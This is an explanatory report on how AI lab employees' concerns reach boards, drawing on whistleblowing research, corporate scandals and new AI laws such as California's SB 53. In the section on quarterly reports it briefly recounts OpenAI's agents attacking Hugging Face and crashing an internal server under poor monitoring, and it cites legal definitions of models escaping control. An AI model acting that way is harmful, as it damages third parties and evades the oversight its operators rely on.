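If complaints about leaders often take three or four years to become public, most of those that arose in 2025 and 2026 will not appear until about 2029. Former Anthropic employees have publicly accused its founders of dishonesty far less often than former OpenAI employees have accused Altman. This is modest evidence of the founders' honesty in the company's early years, though Anthropic's severance agreements barred criticism by default until mid-2024. It is very weak evidence about 2026, when the company was much larger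 and many of the people best placed to complain still worked there.

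## What whistleblowing in other industries shows

The public record on AI labs is too thin to show how often employees hold back a concern, or what usually happens to those who speak up. Researchers have studied both questions for decades in banks, hospitals, manufacturers and government agencies, some with access to companies' own records. Investigators and reporters have also reconstructed what the directors of Theranos, Wells Fargo and Boeing knew as serious problems developed at each company. None of this work covers a frontier lab, and labs are unusual employers, so some of the findings will not apply to them.

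### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 whistleblowers to help governments design an office that would receive tips about AI companies. They picked the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project, a US nonprofit, and one on Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common. The researchers spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, reading interviews and press reports, and left data fields blank when they had too little evidence.

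Some information about the 30 whistleblowers is missing, so the figures are given as ranges. At least 17 suffered retaliation and three more may have (57–67%). Harassment was the most common form (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%), and at least four people received death threats. At least 43% had feared retaliation before they came forward.

A list of famous whistleblowers can't show the risk of reporting a concern, though a lab employee could easily read 57–67% that way. Suppose 10,000 people report serious wrongdoing and employers punish 1,000 of them, or 10%. If 20 of those 1,000 become well known, because a dismissal or a lawsuit makes a good story, and only 10 of the other 9,000 do, employers will have punished 67% of the people on a list of the well-known cases. The bias could also run the other way, since a company that punishes someone quickly enough may stop the story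 from coming out. Beri and Baker say that their sample leans towards famous cases and includes only people whose reports succeeded. Even with a fair sample of 30, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 80%.

Half of the whistleblowers in these cases first reported inside their organisation, but at least 83% eventually reported to someone outside. Research on less famous whistleblowers has found the same shift from internal to external reporting. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. So in about half of these cases somebody inside had an early chance to act, although the data don't show how often that person was a director.

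### Who brings fraud to light

A study that starts from the wrongdoing avoids part of this problem, because it also picks up cases that no whistleblower exposed. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales began with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They kept the ones against US companies with at least $750 million in assets and dropped those that judges had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. A few more filters left 216 alleged frauds, including Enron and WorldCom. They then searched press coverage, about 800 articles per case, to work out who had started the events that exposed each one.

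Employees accounted for 17% of cases, journalists and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for 10%, the SEC for 7% and shareholders for 3%. When the researchers weighted cases by the size of the fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose to 24%. The researchers used a strict definition, crediting the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of The Wall Street Journal because Sherron Watkins, the vice-president famous as the Enron whistleblower, added her information after the story had begun to come out.

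If an employee tells a director about a fraud and the board stops it early, the share price may never collapse and shareholders may never sue, so this sample may miss it. The study therefore counts frauds that a company's internal checks failed to contain, and it can't show how often reporting privately to a director works.

Money seems to have encouraged employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep 15–30% of the money recovered. These rewards are more often available in health care, because the government pays for a large share of it. Employees exposed 41% of health-care frauds, compared with 14% elsewhere, and the gap remained after controlling for regulation and the typical number of management layers in an industry. Health care also had a lower share of frivolous suits than other industries, so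 the rewards do not appear to have led to many false claims. By contrast, there was no evidence that the job protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act affected employees' willingness to come forward, though the data covered only a couple of years after it passed.

Of the employees in the study who gave their names, 82% said their employer had dismissed them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties as a result. Many told reporters they would not do it again. Like Beri and Baker's figure, this is not a general rate, because it leaves out people who protected themselves by staying anonymous and depends on the employees' own accounts. In the 29% of named cases that involved wrongful-dismissal suits, the researchers also could not tell whether the employees had lost their jobs for speaking up or had spoken up in revenge for losing them.

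### How often employers punish people who report

Surveys of ordinary workers avoid the bias towards famous cases. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, a US nonprofit whose members include many corporate ethics departments, has for years asked employees whether they saw misconduct at work, whether they reported it and what happened next. Its 2020 survey covered about 14,000 people in ten countries. Of the Americans who had reported misconduct, 79% said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017.

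| Source | People counted | Share who suffered retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Beri and Baker | 30 well-known whistleblowers, 1978–2020 | 57–67% |
| Dyck and colleagues | Named employees who exposed an alleged fraud at a large US company | 82%, by their own account |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2017 | US workers who said they had reported misconduct of any kind | 44%, by their own account |
| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, 2020 | The same group three years later | 79%, by their own account |

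Managers are unlikely to have become almost twice as vindictive in three years. The pandemic, changes in who answered the survey, and a broader sense of what counts as retaliation could all have contributed to the rise in perceived retaliation. Employees also judge for themselves why something happened to them, so the survey may count a poor appraisal that would have come anyway. Over the same period, the share of people who reported the misconduct they saw rose from 69% to 86%, so higher perceived retaliation doesn't always go with less reporting.

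A lab employee would benefit from knowing how likely people in similar jobs are to be harmed for taking a concern about a leader to a director. Nobody has published that figure for any industry. A company could estimate it by comparing the pay, promotions and departures of everyone who files a report, in the two or three years afterward, with those of similar colleagues who did not file one. It already has the data and would not need to name anyone.

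### What employees keep from their bosses

Most people who notice a problem never become whistleblowers, so the research on silence is at least as relevant as the research on retaliation. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for an MBA. Milliken and Morrison had argued in 2000 that a whole workforce can learn to be silent, and they did the interviews partly to see whether employees described this themselves.

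Thirty-four of the 40 people had at least once kept quiet with a boss about something they considered important, and only about half felt generally comfortable raising concerns. They most often kept quiet about the competence or performance of a boss or colleague (15 people) and problems with how the organisation worked (14). Eight had kept quiet about ethics or fairness. One man in financial services thought a colleague was being forced out unjustly and felt "a moral imperative to act", but did nothing.

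The people Milliken and colleagues interviewed were almost as quiet about problems with processes as about problems with people, whereas lab employees criticise policy far more readily than they accuse a leader. This contrast is some evidence for OpenAI's claim that its staff debate unusually freely. However, the interviews were about telling a boss that something in the office was broken, which is different from signing a petition about the whole industry.

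The reasons people gave were a mixture:

- 12 feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer";
- 11 feared damaging relationships they relied on;
- 10 thought it would make no difference;
- 9 feared retaliation or punishment;
- 8 did not want to hurt someone else.

Beri and Baker's whistleblowers, who did eventually speak, had faced a similar combination of deterrents. At least 14 of the 30 had to overcome social pressure, 13 a fear of retaliation and 12 a doubt that anyone would act. Both samples are small, but in each, fear of retaliation was only one of several deterrents of roughly equal weight. A law or company policy that forbids managers to dismiss whistleblowers can't stop colleagues from thinking them disloyal, and it doesn't reassure someone who is reluctant to hurt a boss they like.

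Twenty-six of the 34 people who had kept quiet believed that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Many had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to others, as the 2000 theory predicted. A director therefore can't assume that someone will report a problem to the board just because many people can see it. But the sample was 40 volunteers, who were probably more worried about promotion than most workers, and the interviewers asked specifically about times when they had kept quiet. The 85% figure mostly shows that nearly everyone has done so at some point.

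Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan later used a laboratory experiment, a survey of health-care workers and a survey across many industries to study why employees stay silent. They concluded that feeling powerless is one of the root causes, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*. Ilya Sutskever's long wait before approaching OpenAI's outside directors suggests that even a board member can feel powerless.

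### Hotlines on paper and in use

Most large US companies have a whistleblowing hotline. In *Paper Versus Practice*, Soltes (2020) tested whether these hotlines work. He contacted nearly 250 companies four times each, describing a possible case of accounting manipulation, bribery, harassment or discrimination and asking what to do. At 20% of the companies he met at least one obstacle, such as a disconnected phone line, a bounced email or a link to the wrong page. About 10% did not respond in a reasonable time.

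The great majority of companies did answer, and *The Difficulty of Being Good* (Soltes, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, concluded that complaints about companies routinely ignoring reports were overstated. It also found that 13% of the companies discouraged anonymous reports, and that these companies were more likely to have recent regulatory violations or signs of weak internal controls. Staff may therefore find it hardest to report concerns at the companies where directors most need to hear them.

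Companies also sometimes answer reports without investigating them. A fraud examiner at the security company ADT wrote that its hotline received more than 100 fraud allegations a year, but that before 2014 nobody had adequately investigated the ones it could have acted on. At least seven calls over two years had pointed to a theft that cost the company more than $100,000. In another of Soltes' examples, the broadcaster 21st Century Fox responded to allegations about a television host by saying that no employee had ever complained about him on its hotline. People familiar with the company said nobody there had talked about having a hotline. Before directors treat a lack of hotline reports as evidence of good conduct, they should check whether employees know about the hotline.

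Soltes also cites a finding that 83% of the people who took tips to the SEC had first raised the matter at work. Hotlines that work well could still produce this figure. For example, if 1,000 employees report internally, 900 are satisfied and the other 100 go to the SEC, along with 20 who went there directly, then 100 of the SEC's 120 tipsters (83%) will have reported internally first.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analyzed nearly two million reports from over 1,000 listed US companies. It found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and fewer and cheaper lawsuits. In an early version of the results, which NAVEX published, companies that used their reporting system one standard deviation more had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits, paid 20.4% less in settlements, and saw no increase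 in complaints to regulators. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018) concludes that a busy hotline is a sign of managers who deal with problems early, and doesn't necessarily mean that a company has more problems.

That interpretation is plausible, but the data can't prove it. Managers who listen may receive more reports and also break fewer laws, in which case installing a hotline at a badly run company would change little. The data came from NAVEX, the largest vendor of these systems, which has an interest in the result, although the paper went through academic review. The researchers could see how often managers opened a report but did not measure whether any director heard about it.

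About 55% of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment, 8% workplace safety and 0.7% accounting, the one subject for which federal law requires a hotline. If a lab's reports followed the same proportions, a director who saw only the total would learn mostly about personnel complaints, not the dangers that worry AI safety staff. To give its board useful numbers, the lab would need to separately count reports about model safety and reports about senior leaders.

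According to the Journal of Accountancy, researchers found that directors on audit committees considered anonymous reports less credible than signed ones and were less willing to spend money investigating them. A study of 84 senior internal auditors had similar results. Directors have some reason for this, since they can't ask an anonymous reporter questions. But employees are most drawn to anonymity when complaining about a powerful person, so outside directors are inclined to discount the complaints that most need their attention.

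### Theranos

Theranos was a Silicon Valley start-up that claimed to run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. In *Bad Blood* (2018), John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed the company, describes two occasions when insiders told directors that something was wrong.

In 2008 the general counsel of Theranos and a senior sales executive told a director that the founder and chief executive, Elizabeth Holmes, had been giving the board unrealistic revenue forecasts. The directors agreed to replace her, but when they called her in, she talked them out of it over about two hours. Within weeks she dismissed the two men who had raised the concern. Sutskever withheld his memo from Altman to avoid a similar outcome.

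By 2014 the board of Theranos was full of eminent former officials, few of whom could evaluate blood tests. One of them was George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, whose grandson Tyler worked at the company. Tyler emailed Elizabeth Holmes, the chief executive, about unreliable results and quality checks he thought were misleading, and her deputy sent a contemptuous reply. Tyler resigned and told his grandfather what he had seen. Erika Cheung, a colleague from the laboratory, backed him up over dinner at George Shultz's house, but George Shultz believed Holmes.

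Few employees will have better access to a director than that, and it made no difference. George Shultz had no independent way to check a technical claim, so he had to choose whether to believe a 23-year-old or a chief executive he admired. In 2023, OpenAI's directors had complaints from two of the company's most senior people, with screenshots, which probably explains why they acted and Shultz did not.

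Theranos' lawyers later threatened to sue Tyler Shultz for revealing trade secrets, and his parents spent more than $400,000 on his defence. The company collapsed after the Journal published its first article in October 2015 and federal inspectors, whom Cheung had written to, examined its laboratory. Holmes had nearly all the votes by then, so the directors might have been unable to remove her even if they had believed the warnings.

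### Wells Fargo

For years, employees of Wells Fargo, a large US bank, opened accounts that customers had not asked for, because managers set sales targets that many employees found impossible to meet honestly. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties and disclosed that it had fired about 5,300 people for this over five years.

Several former Wells Fargo employees told CNN that they had called the bank's ethics line to report the false accounts and then lost their jobs. One of them, Bill Bado, had emailed the personnel department in September 2013. The bank dismissed him eight days later, citing lateness. CNN's cases don't show how common this was, and an employee who expects to be dismissed for a poor record has a reason to call an ethics line first. But in 2017 a federal agency ordered the bank to rehire a manager who had lost his job after reporting suspected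 fraud to his superiors and the ethics line, and to pay him $5.4 million. The bank disputed the order.

Wells Fargo's independent directors commissioned an investigation. Lawyers interviewed about 100 people and published their findings in April 2017. The board had known since early 2014 that sales practices were a risk, and its risk committee had asked about them. In May 2015 managers told the committee about roughly 230 dismissals but didn't give the total for the whole bank. Directors learned of the 5,300 dismissals when the bank's settlement became public more than a year later. The investigators also found that the head of the retail bank had played down the problem in presentations to the board.

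The figure of 230 misled the directors without anyone having to lie about it. They had asked the right question, but the number was too small to alarm them, and the calls that would have shown cause for alarm went to the managers who ran the ethics line. Soltes notes that the officers who received numerous hotline reports about the accounts did nothing to stop the practice. If one director had read a random sample of the calls each quarter, the board might have realised what the figure left out.

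### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a flight-control system that relied on a single sensor had pushed the nose down. Shareholders sued the directors, and in September 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, let them pursue their main claim, that the directors had failed in their duty to set up a system that brings serious risks to the board's attention.

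The judge had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true, but the allegations drew on Boeing's own records. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the directors set aside no regular time to discuss it, and managers had no procedure for reporting safety problems to the board. Staff had raised concerns about the aircraft and its production with managers, but those concerns had gone no higher. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety and to appoint an ombudsperson for employees who do safety work on the regulator's behalf.

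Some Boeing employees had good reason to hesitate to report concerns. In a 2016 company survey that congressional investigators later published, 39% of responding staff who certified aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2024, an expert panel convened by the FAA found that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, and that some employees were still reluctant to speak up.

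Ed Pierson, a former manager, did write to the board. In mid-2018 he had warned the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers at its factory were making mistakes, and had recommended stopping the line. He retired that August. He told Congress that he wrote to the chief executive after the first crash and to the directors in February 2019, about three weeks before the second. Investigators have blamed the crashes mainly on the design of the flight-control system, so Pierson probably identified the wrong problem. But if the directors had taken his letter seriously, they would have had to ask who reported to them on safety, and would have found that nobody did.

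### Where AI labs differ

Findings that depend little on the industry should also hold at AI labs. Executives decide what goes into board papers, employees learn what is safe to say by watching colleagues, and directors find it hard to believe a junior critic over a chief executive they like. These findings apply most directly to complaints about a leader's honesty, because a chief executive who misreports a safety test to the board is doing much the same thing at a lab as at a bank.

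Lessons from other industries apply less well to concerns about the technology itself, because many of these concerns, as the Right to Warn signatories pointed out, involve nothing illegal. The people in Dyck and colleagues' sample were exposing fraud. In Beri and Baker's, the largest categories were fraud (23%) and safety violations (20%). An employee who reports that a bank is inventing accounts is describing something that has already happened and that a director can confirm, whereas a warning that next year's model may be impossible to control is a forecast on which informed colleagues disagree. A sensible director might ignore that warning without being captured or weak. The research also can't show how often such forecasts are right, since it mostly collects cases in which the wrongdoing was real.

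Lab employees also have more to lose. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10–30% of a fine, so replacing $2.5 million of unvested equity on those terms would require a fine of between about $8 million and $25 million. The fine would have to be larger still to allow for the chance that the tip fails. Beri and Baker suggest for this reason that AI whistleblowers may need a larger share than the SEC offers. Unless AI laws come to carry fines on that scale, the health-care results are a poor guide to what rewards would achieve at labs. Large equity stakes also give innocent colleagues a strong reason to resent anyone whose complaint might delay a listing or a share sale.

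On the other hand, rival labs hire quickly. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43–57% of the people in the 30-case sample, and Dyck and colleagues found that many had to change industry and sometimes move to another town. A well-known AI researcher who leaves one lab on bad terms can usually join another lab or a nonprofit. So fear of unemployment should be weaker at AI labs than in most of the workplaces researchers have studied, at least for senior technical staff. Being able to find another job does less to reduce fear of a bad reputation, because the field is small and people at different labs know each other.

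Secrecy at AI labs is harder to compare with secrecy in other industries. Theranos invoked trade secrets against Tyler Shultz when it had little worth stealing, and Cambridge Analytica's Christopher Wylie risked being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement when he described how the firm had harvested Facebook profiles. Katyal argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that trade secrecy often keeps harmful uses of AI from scrutiny. But foreign spies do want frontier models, so intelligence agencies are a closer comparison than banks. Congress has given US intelligence staff a legal way to report concerns to people cleared to hear secrets, starting with an inspector general. The nearest equivalent for a lab employee is a board member, who may have no staff to check a technical claim and may meet with the chief executive later that day.

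Finally, the other companies had specialist regulators. Cheung could write to officials who had the power to inspect a Theranos laboratory, and banking regulators could demand Wells Fargo's records. In the United States, no agency licenses or inspects frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described systemic opacity in the industry and listed whistleblower protection and outside evaluation among the main ways to reduce it. Without a regulator who can check claims independently, more depends on a lab's board, and a director who wrongly dismisses a warning is less likely to find out from an inspector. Boeing's regulator, the FAA, had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, however.

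The outside assessors now entering AI labs are the closest thing the labs have to inspectors, but the labs choose them. Dyck and colleagues found that an auditor who exposed a client's fraud was more likely to lose that client than one who did not, and they found no significant evidence that other companies rewarded the auditor with new business. An assessor that depends on a handful of labs for access has at least as much to lose as an auditor if it embarrasses one of them.

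## Whether formal channels and new laws change what boards hear

Outside assessors are one of several measures that labs and lawmakers have tried since 2024. Some labs have published policies on raising concerns, California now requires the largest developers to pass certain employees' reports to their directors, and Congress is considering a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. An employee with a concern about a leader would want to know whether a measure covers her, who will read her report, and what happens if that reader works for the leader.

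| Measure | Who may use it | Who receives the report | If it accuses the chief executive or a director |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy on raising concerns | Staff | Managers, company lawyers, compliance staff or a hotline | No separate procedure that outside reviewers could find |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2024 version) | Staff | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Directors, but only if the report is about that officer |
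| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of serious incidents | The company, which must inform officers and directors every quarter | The company need not share it with the accused |
| New York's RAISE Act | Anyone, but with no protection for employees | A state office | No special rule |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, directors, shareholders and former staff | A company channel or a public authority | The employee can go straight to the authority |
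| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Congress, the Justice Department or a boss | The employee can go straight to the government |
| Embedded evaluators | Staff whom the company allows to talk | The evaluator | Depends on the contract |

### What the companies promise

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The July 2025 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, noted that OpenAI did so only after the press exposed its exit agreements, and that none of the other six companies assessed had published their policies in full. OpenAI expanded its policy in January 2026, but AIWI still found no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. A hotline report accusing Altman would presumably go first to lawyers or compliance staff who ultimately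 answer to him.

Anthropic has come closer to offering staff a direct line to the board. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, the company promised that staff could report breaches anonymously to its Responsible Scaling Officer, and that reports about the officer's own conduct could go to one or more directors. But a co-founder has held the officer's job, so a report accusing Dario Amodei would go to someone who founded the company with him.

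Google and Meta run general reporting lines for breaches of their codes of conduct. xAI wrote in its 2025 risk framework that its staff are protected when they report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. These reports would go to a compliance department or a public official, with no obvious route to an outside director.

### California's quarterly reports to directors

California appears to have the only law in force that requires an AI lab to tell its directors what employees have reported. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These developers must run an internal process for anonymous reports and send each person who makes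 one a monthly update on what they have done about it. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses.

According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal think tank LawAI, the quarterly reports are the channel's most important feature because they let the board check on the people who run it. The monthly updates may matter as much to staff who have given up on complaining, because the updates show that someone is investigating.

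OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows why the timing matters. Two employees warned senior leaders about poor monitoring months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. If they had filed a qualifying report through the anonymous process by March, the directors should have seen it by the end of June. But if an employee had reported the problem on 4 July, when the agents crashed an internal server, the company could have waited until the end of September to tell the board, long after the attack.

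A report qualifies only if the employee believes in good faith that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". That means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which it gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify, nor would a cyberattack of any size that a person directed. The two OpenAI employees might have had to argue that poor monitoring could lead to a billion-dollar attack, which is hard to show in advance.

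The law guarantees the anonymous process only to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide. The definition leaves out contractors, whom labs often hire to test models. Because it is part of California's labour code, it also doesn't cover people whose contracts fall under other law, such as Google DeepMind's London staff. Employees outside the definition can still report breaches of SB 53 to a manager or the government under the state's general whistleblower law. LawAI thinks they can probably use the anonymous channel for that too, although the act mentions only covered employees.

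In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only lab publicly known to meet both the computing and revenue thresholds. Labs rarely publish how much computing they use in training, so other labs probably met both thresholds too.

### When the report accuses the chief executive

SB 53 covers only some lies to a board. It forbids a lab to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with its published safety framework, but a court might not treat a chief executive's remark to his directors as a statement by the company. Breaking the framework is a clearer violation. Murati testified that Altman wrongly told her the legal department had excused a model from a safety review. If that happened now, and OpenAI's published framework required the review, a covered employee could report an attempt to skip it and describe the remark as evidence. If the review were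 only an internal custom, the employee would have to show that the model posed a catastrophic risk. The law's reporting process would not cover Altman's ownership of the startup fund or his alleged attempt to turn directors against Toner.

The rule about accused leaders releases the company from its duty to show them the report, but it doesn't forbid anyone to tell them about it. The other officers still receive the report, and they all work for the chief executive. The people who run the process probably do too. At Anthropic, a report accusing Dario Amodei would go to the company's president, his sister Daniela, unless it accused her too.

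An employee who writes to a director outside the process may not be protected. The act protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. It doesn't mention directors. A court could well decide that the board has authority over everyone, but a researcher who sends a director a memo, as Leopold Aschenbrenner did, can't be sure of that beforehand.

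LawAI also found that an employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous process, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" the report to have a retaliation claim. Suppose an engineer misreads a log and honestly reports a danger that doesn't exist. She has used the process properly, but if her manager identifies her and punishes her, she may have no claim under the new section.

An employee who does qualify has stronger legal protection than most. A judge can order temporary relief before the case ends, must consider how the retaliation might discourage colleagues from speaking, and can keep the order in force during an appeal. The fine for retaliation is small, at up to $10,000 per violation according to LawAI, compared with up to $1 million for breaking the act's publication and reporting rules. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $10,000 about every ten minutes. The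 damages an employee could win in her own lawsuit are a greater deterrent.

Starting in January 2027, the attorney general must give legislators and the governor an annual summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The summary will be a rare official count of complaints from lab staff, but it won't include reports that stay inside the companies, so outsiders still won't know how many reports a lab's directors receive each year.

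### New York and Europe

New York nearly adopted broader protection. The version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general. Covering officers would have been useful, since the two people who told OpenAI's directors the most in 2023 were senior executives. But in March 2026 Hochul signed amendments that removed these protections and a requirement for yearly independent audits, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

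The final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. An employee could use its public reporting channel to report serious incidents to a new state office, but the act gives her no protection for doing so and doesn't let her sue a company that breaks it.

New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and reports of dangers that don't involve illegal acts, and LawAI notes that it can apply to a serious risk to a single person. So a contract tester in New York may have better protection than one in San Francisco. But the state's RAISE Act does not require companies to pass employees' concerns to directors.

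The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects a much wider group than California's SB 53, including contractors, shareholders, directors and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer for a whistleblower's actions. LawAI considers SB 53's lack of protection for relatives a weakness, because in the Bay Area both members of a couple often work in AI.

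Under the EU's whistleblower directive, companies with at least 50 workers must set up an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and respond to it within three months. An employee may instead go straight to a public authority, so a complaint about the chief executive need not pass through the company. If she is treated worse after reporting, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason. She can also be protected if she goes to the press, provided the authorities have failed to act or the danger to the public is imminent. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025.

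The directive covers only reports about breaches of EU law. Ignoring a serious danger may be such a breach, because the AI Act requires companies that make the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The main limitation is that most frontier researchers work in the United States or Britain. Someone fired by a San Francisco company under an American contract would struggle to use a European protection. The directive also doesn't require anyone to tell the board, so directors might first hear of a report when a regulator writes to the company.

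DeepMind's London staff fall under Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998. It protects workers, including many contractors, who report a reasonable belief that someone's health or safety is in danger, and voids any contract term that would stop a protected report.

### The bill in Congress

No federal whistleblower law is designed for AI employees, and most private-sector protections apply only to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud against investors. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Senator Chris Coons' announcement, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), said that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage staff from going to the government.

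The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a security weakness, a breach of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger to the public. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, an unofficial summary. A dismissed employee would complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court if it didn't act. She could win reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) adds that she would have six years to file a complaint and that the bill offers no reward for reporting.

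The federal standard differs from California's law mainly in its danger threshold. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that federal employees have used the "substantial and specific" danger standard for decades and that judges have not required an imminent catastrophe. They are advocates, and Koch runs AIWI, but they are right about the threshold. A credible warning that a model would help someone poison ten people might meet the federal standard but would fall far short of California's.

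The bill would not protect an employee for reporting that the chief executive had lied to the board unless the lie concealed a danger, a security weakness or an offence. It also does not appear to give directors any right to see reports.

In June 2026 Grassley and Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September Grassley tried to pass the separate bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill didn't pass, and Legal 500 described it as still pending on 5 November.

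*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers that month. At the start of December, lawmakers were still arguing over what to add to the final defence bill. Unless the protections are included in that bill or pass separately before the new Congress begins in January, their sponsors will have to start again, with Coons's party controlling the Senate and Grassley's in the minority.

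A federal law could also undo what California has done. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would block state laws on AI model development for three years and require audits twice a year. The draft has its own whistleblower protections, but California's SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict, so directors could lose its quarterly reports unless Congress copied or exempted them. Trahan was later reworking another bill to override only weaker state laws, which would make that loss less likely.

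### Telling an evaluator

An employee might prefer to take a concern to an outside evaluator, who has no career at the lab to protect. In early October 2026 Anthropic announced it would give staff from METR, the evaluation nonprofit, access to its offices, hardware and internal tools. It said employees should share information with them, except for categories it considered especially likely to leak, such as model architectures. OpenAI ran a pilot in which METR and Redwood Research assessed its safety systems, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share, Hindustan Times reports.

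Under Anthropic's rule, someone who talks to METR is doing what the company asked unless the subject is on the excluded list. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research lets OpenAI choose which staff the evaluators may speak to, so anyone else who approaches them could be breaking a rule. Anthropic's approach should produce more frank conversations, but its exclusion could be serious. An Anthropic employee who worried that a new design would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor might be unable to tell METR what the design was.

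Employees have several reasons to censor themselves even when the company has approved the conversation:

- A company that redacts findings reads them first. An employee who tells an evaluator about an incident that only four people saw should assume that a manager may recognise the source.
- SB 53 doesn't mention private evaluators among the people an employee can safely tell, and LawAI notes that evaluators themselves have no protection from retaliation under it.
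- METR now employs Ryan Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators suspected of a leak before the October dismissals, according to Mikita Balesni.
- Staff with shares in the company may not want to contribute to a damaging report.

If their contracts allowed it, evaluators could still help directors judge a leader's honesty by comparing what the board was told with the company's records. In the case Tasha McCauley described, in which only one of three ChatGPT variants had safety approval, an evaluator with access to the approvals and the board papers could have found the discrepancy quickly, without asking employees to accuse anyone. But the evaluator would have to be free to report it to outside directors, because if it could report only to the executives who hired it, the board would again depend on those executives for the information.

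On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its commitments include working with an independent external auditor or evaluator and having a board committee. Koch and his co-authors point out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company two days before it dismissed the three researchers. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. OpenAI and Anthropic already had board committees on safety, so that commitment may change more at companies without one. A committee at Meta or SpaceX would still consist of directors whom Zuckerberg or Musk could replace. Staff can tell an auditor or committee about an executive only if they may approach it directly, and a voluntary accord gives them no legal claim if the company punishes them for doing so.

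### Cost, leaks and false complaints

Cost is the weakest objection for companies of this size. Hotline vendors' benchmarks suggest that a typical employer receives around 1.5 reports a year for every 100 employees, so a lab with 5,000 staff would receive about 75. If 55% were personnel complaints, as in the large study of hotline reports, about 34 would remain. An outside lawyer who spent 20 hours on each at $1,000 an hour would cost $680,000 a year, less than 0.15% of $500 million in revenue. Directors' time is scarcer than money, but a few directors could read 34 summaries in a day.

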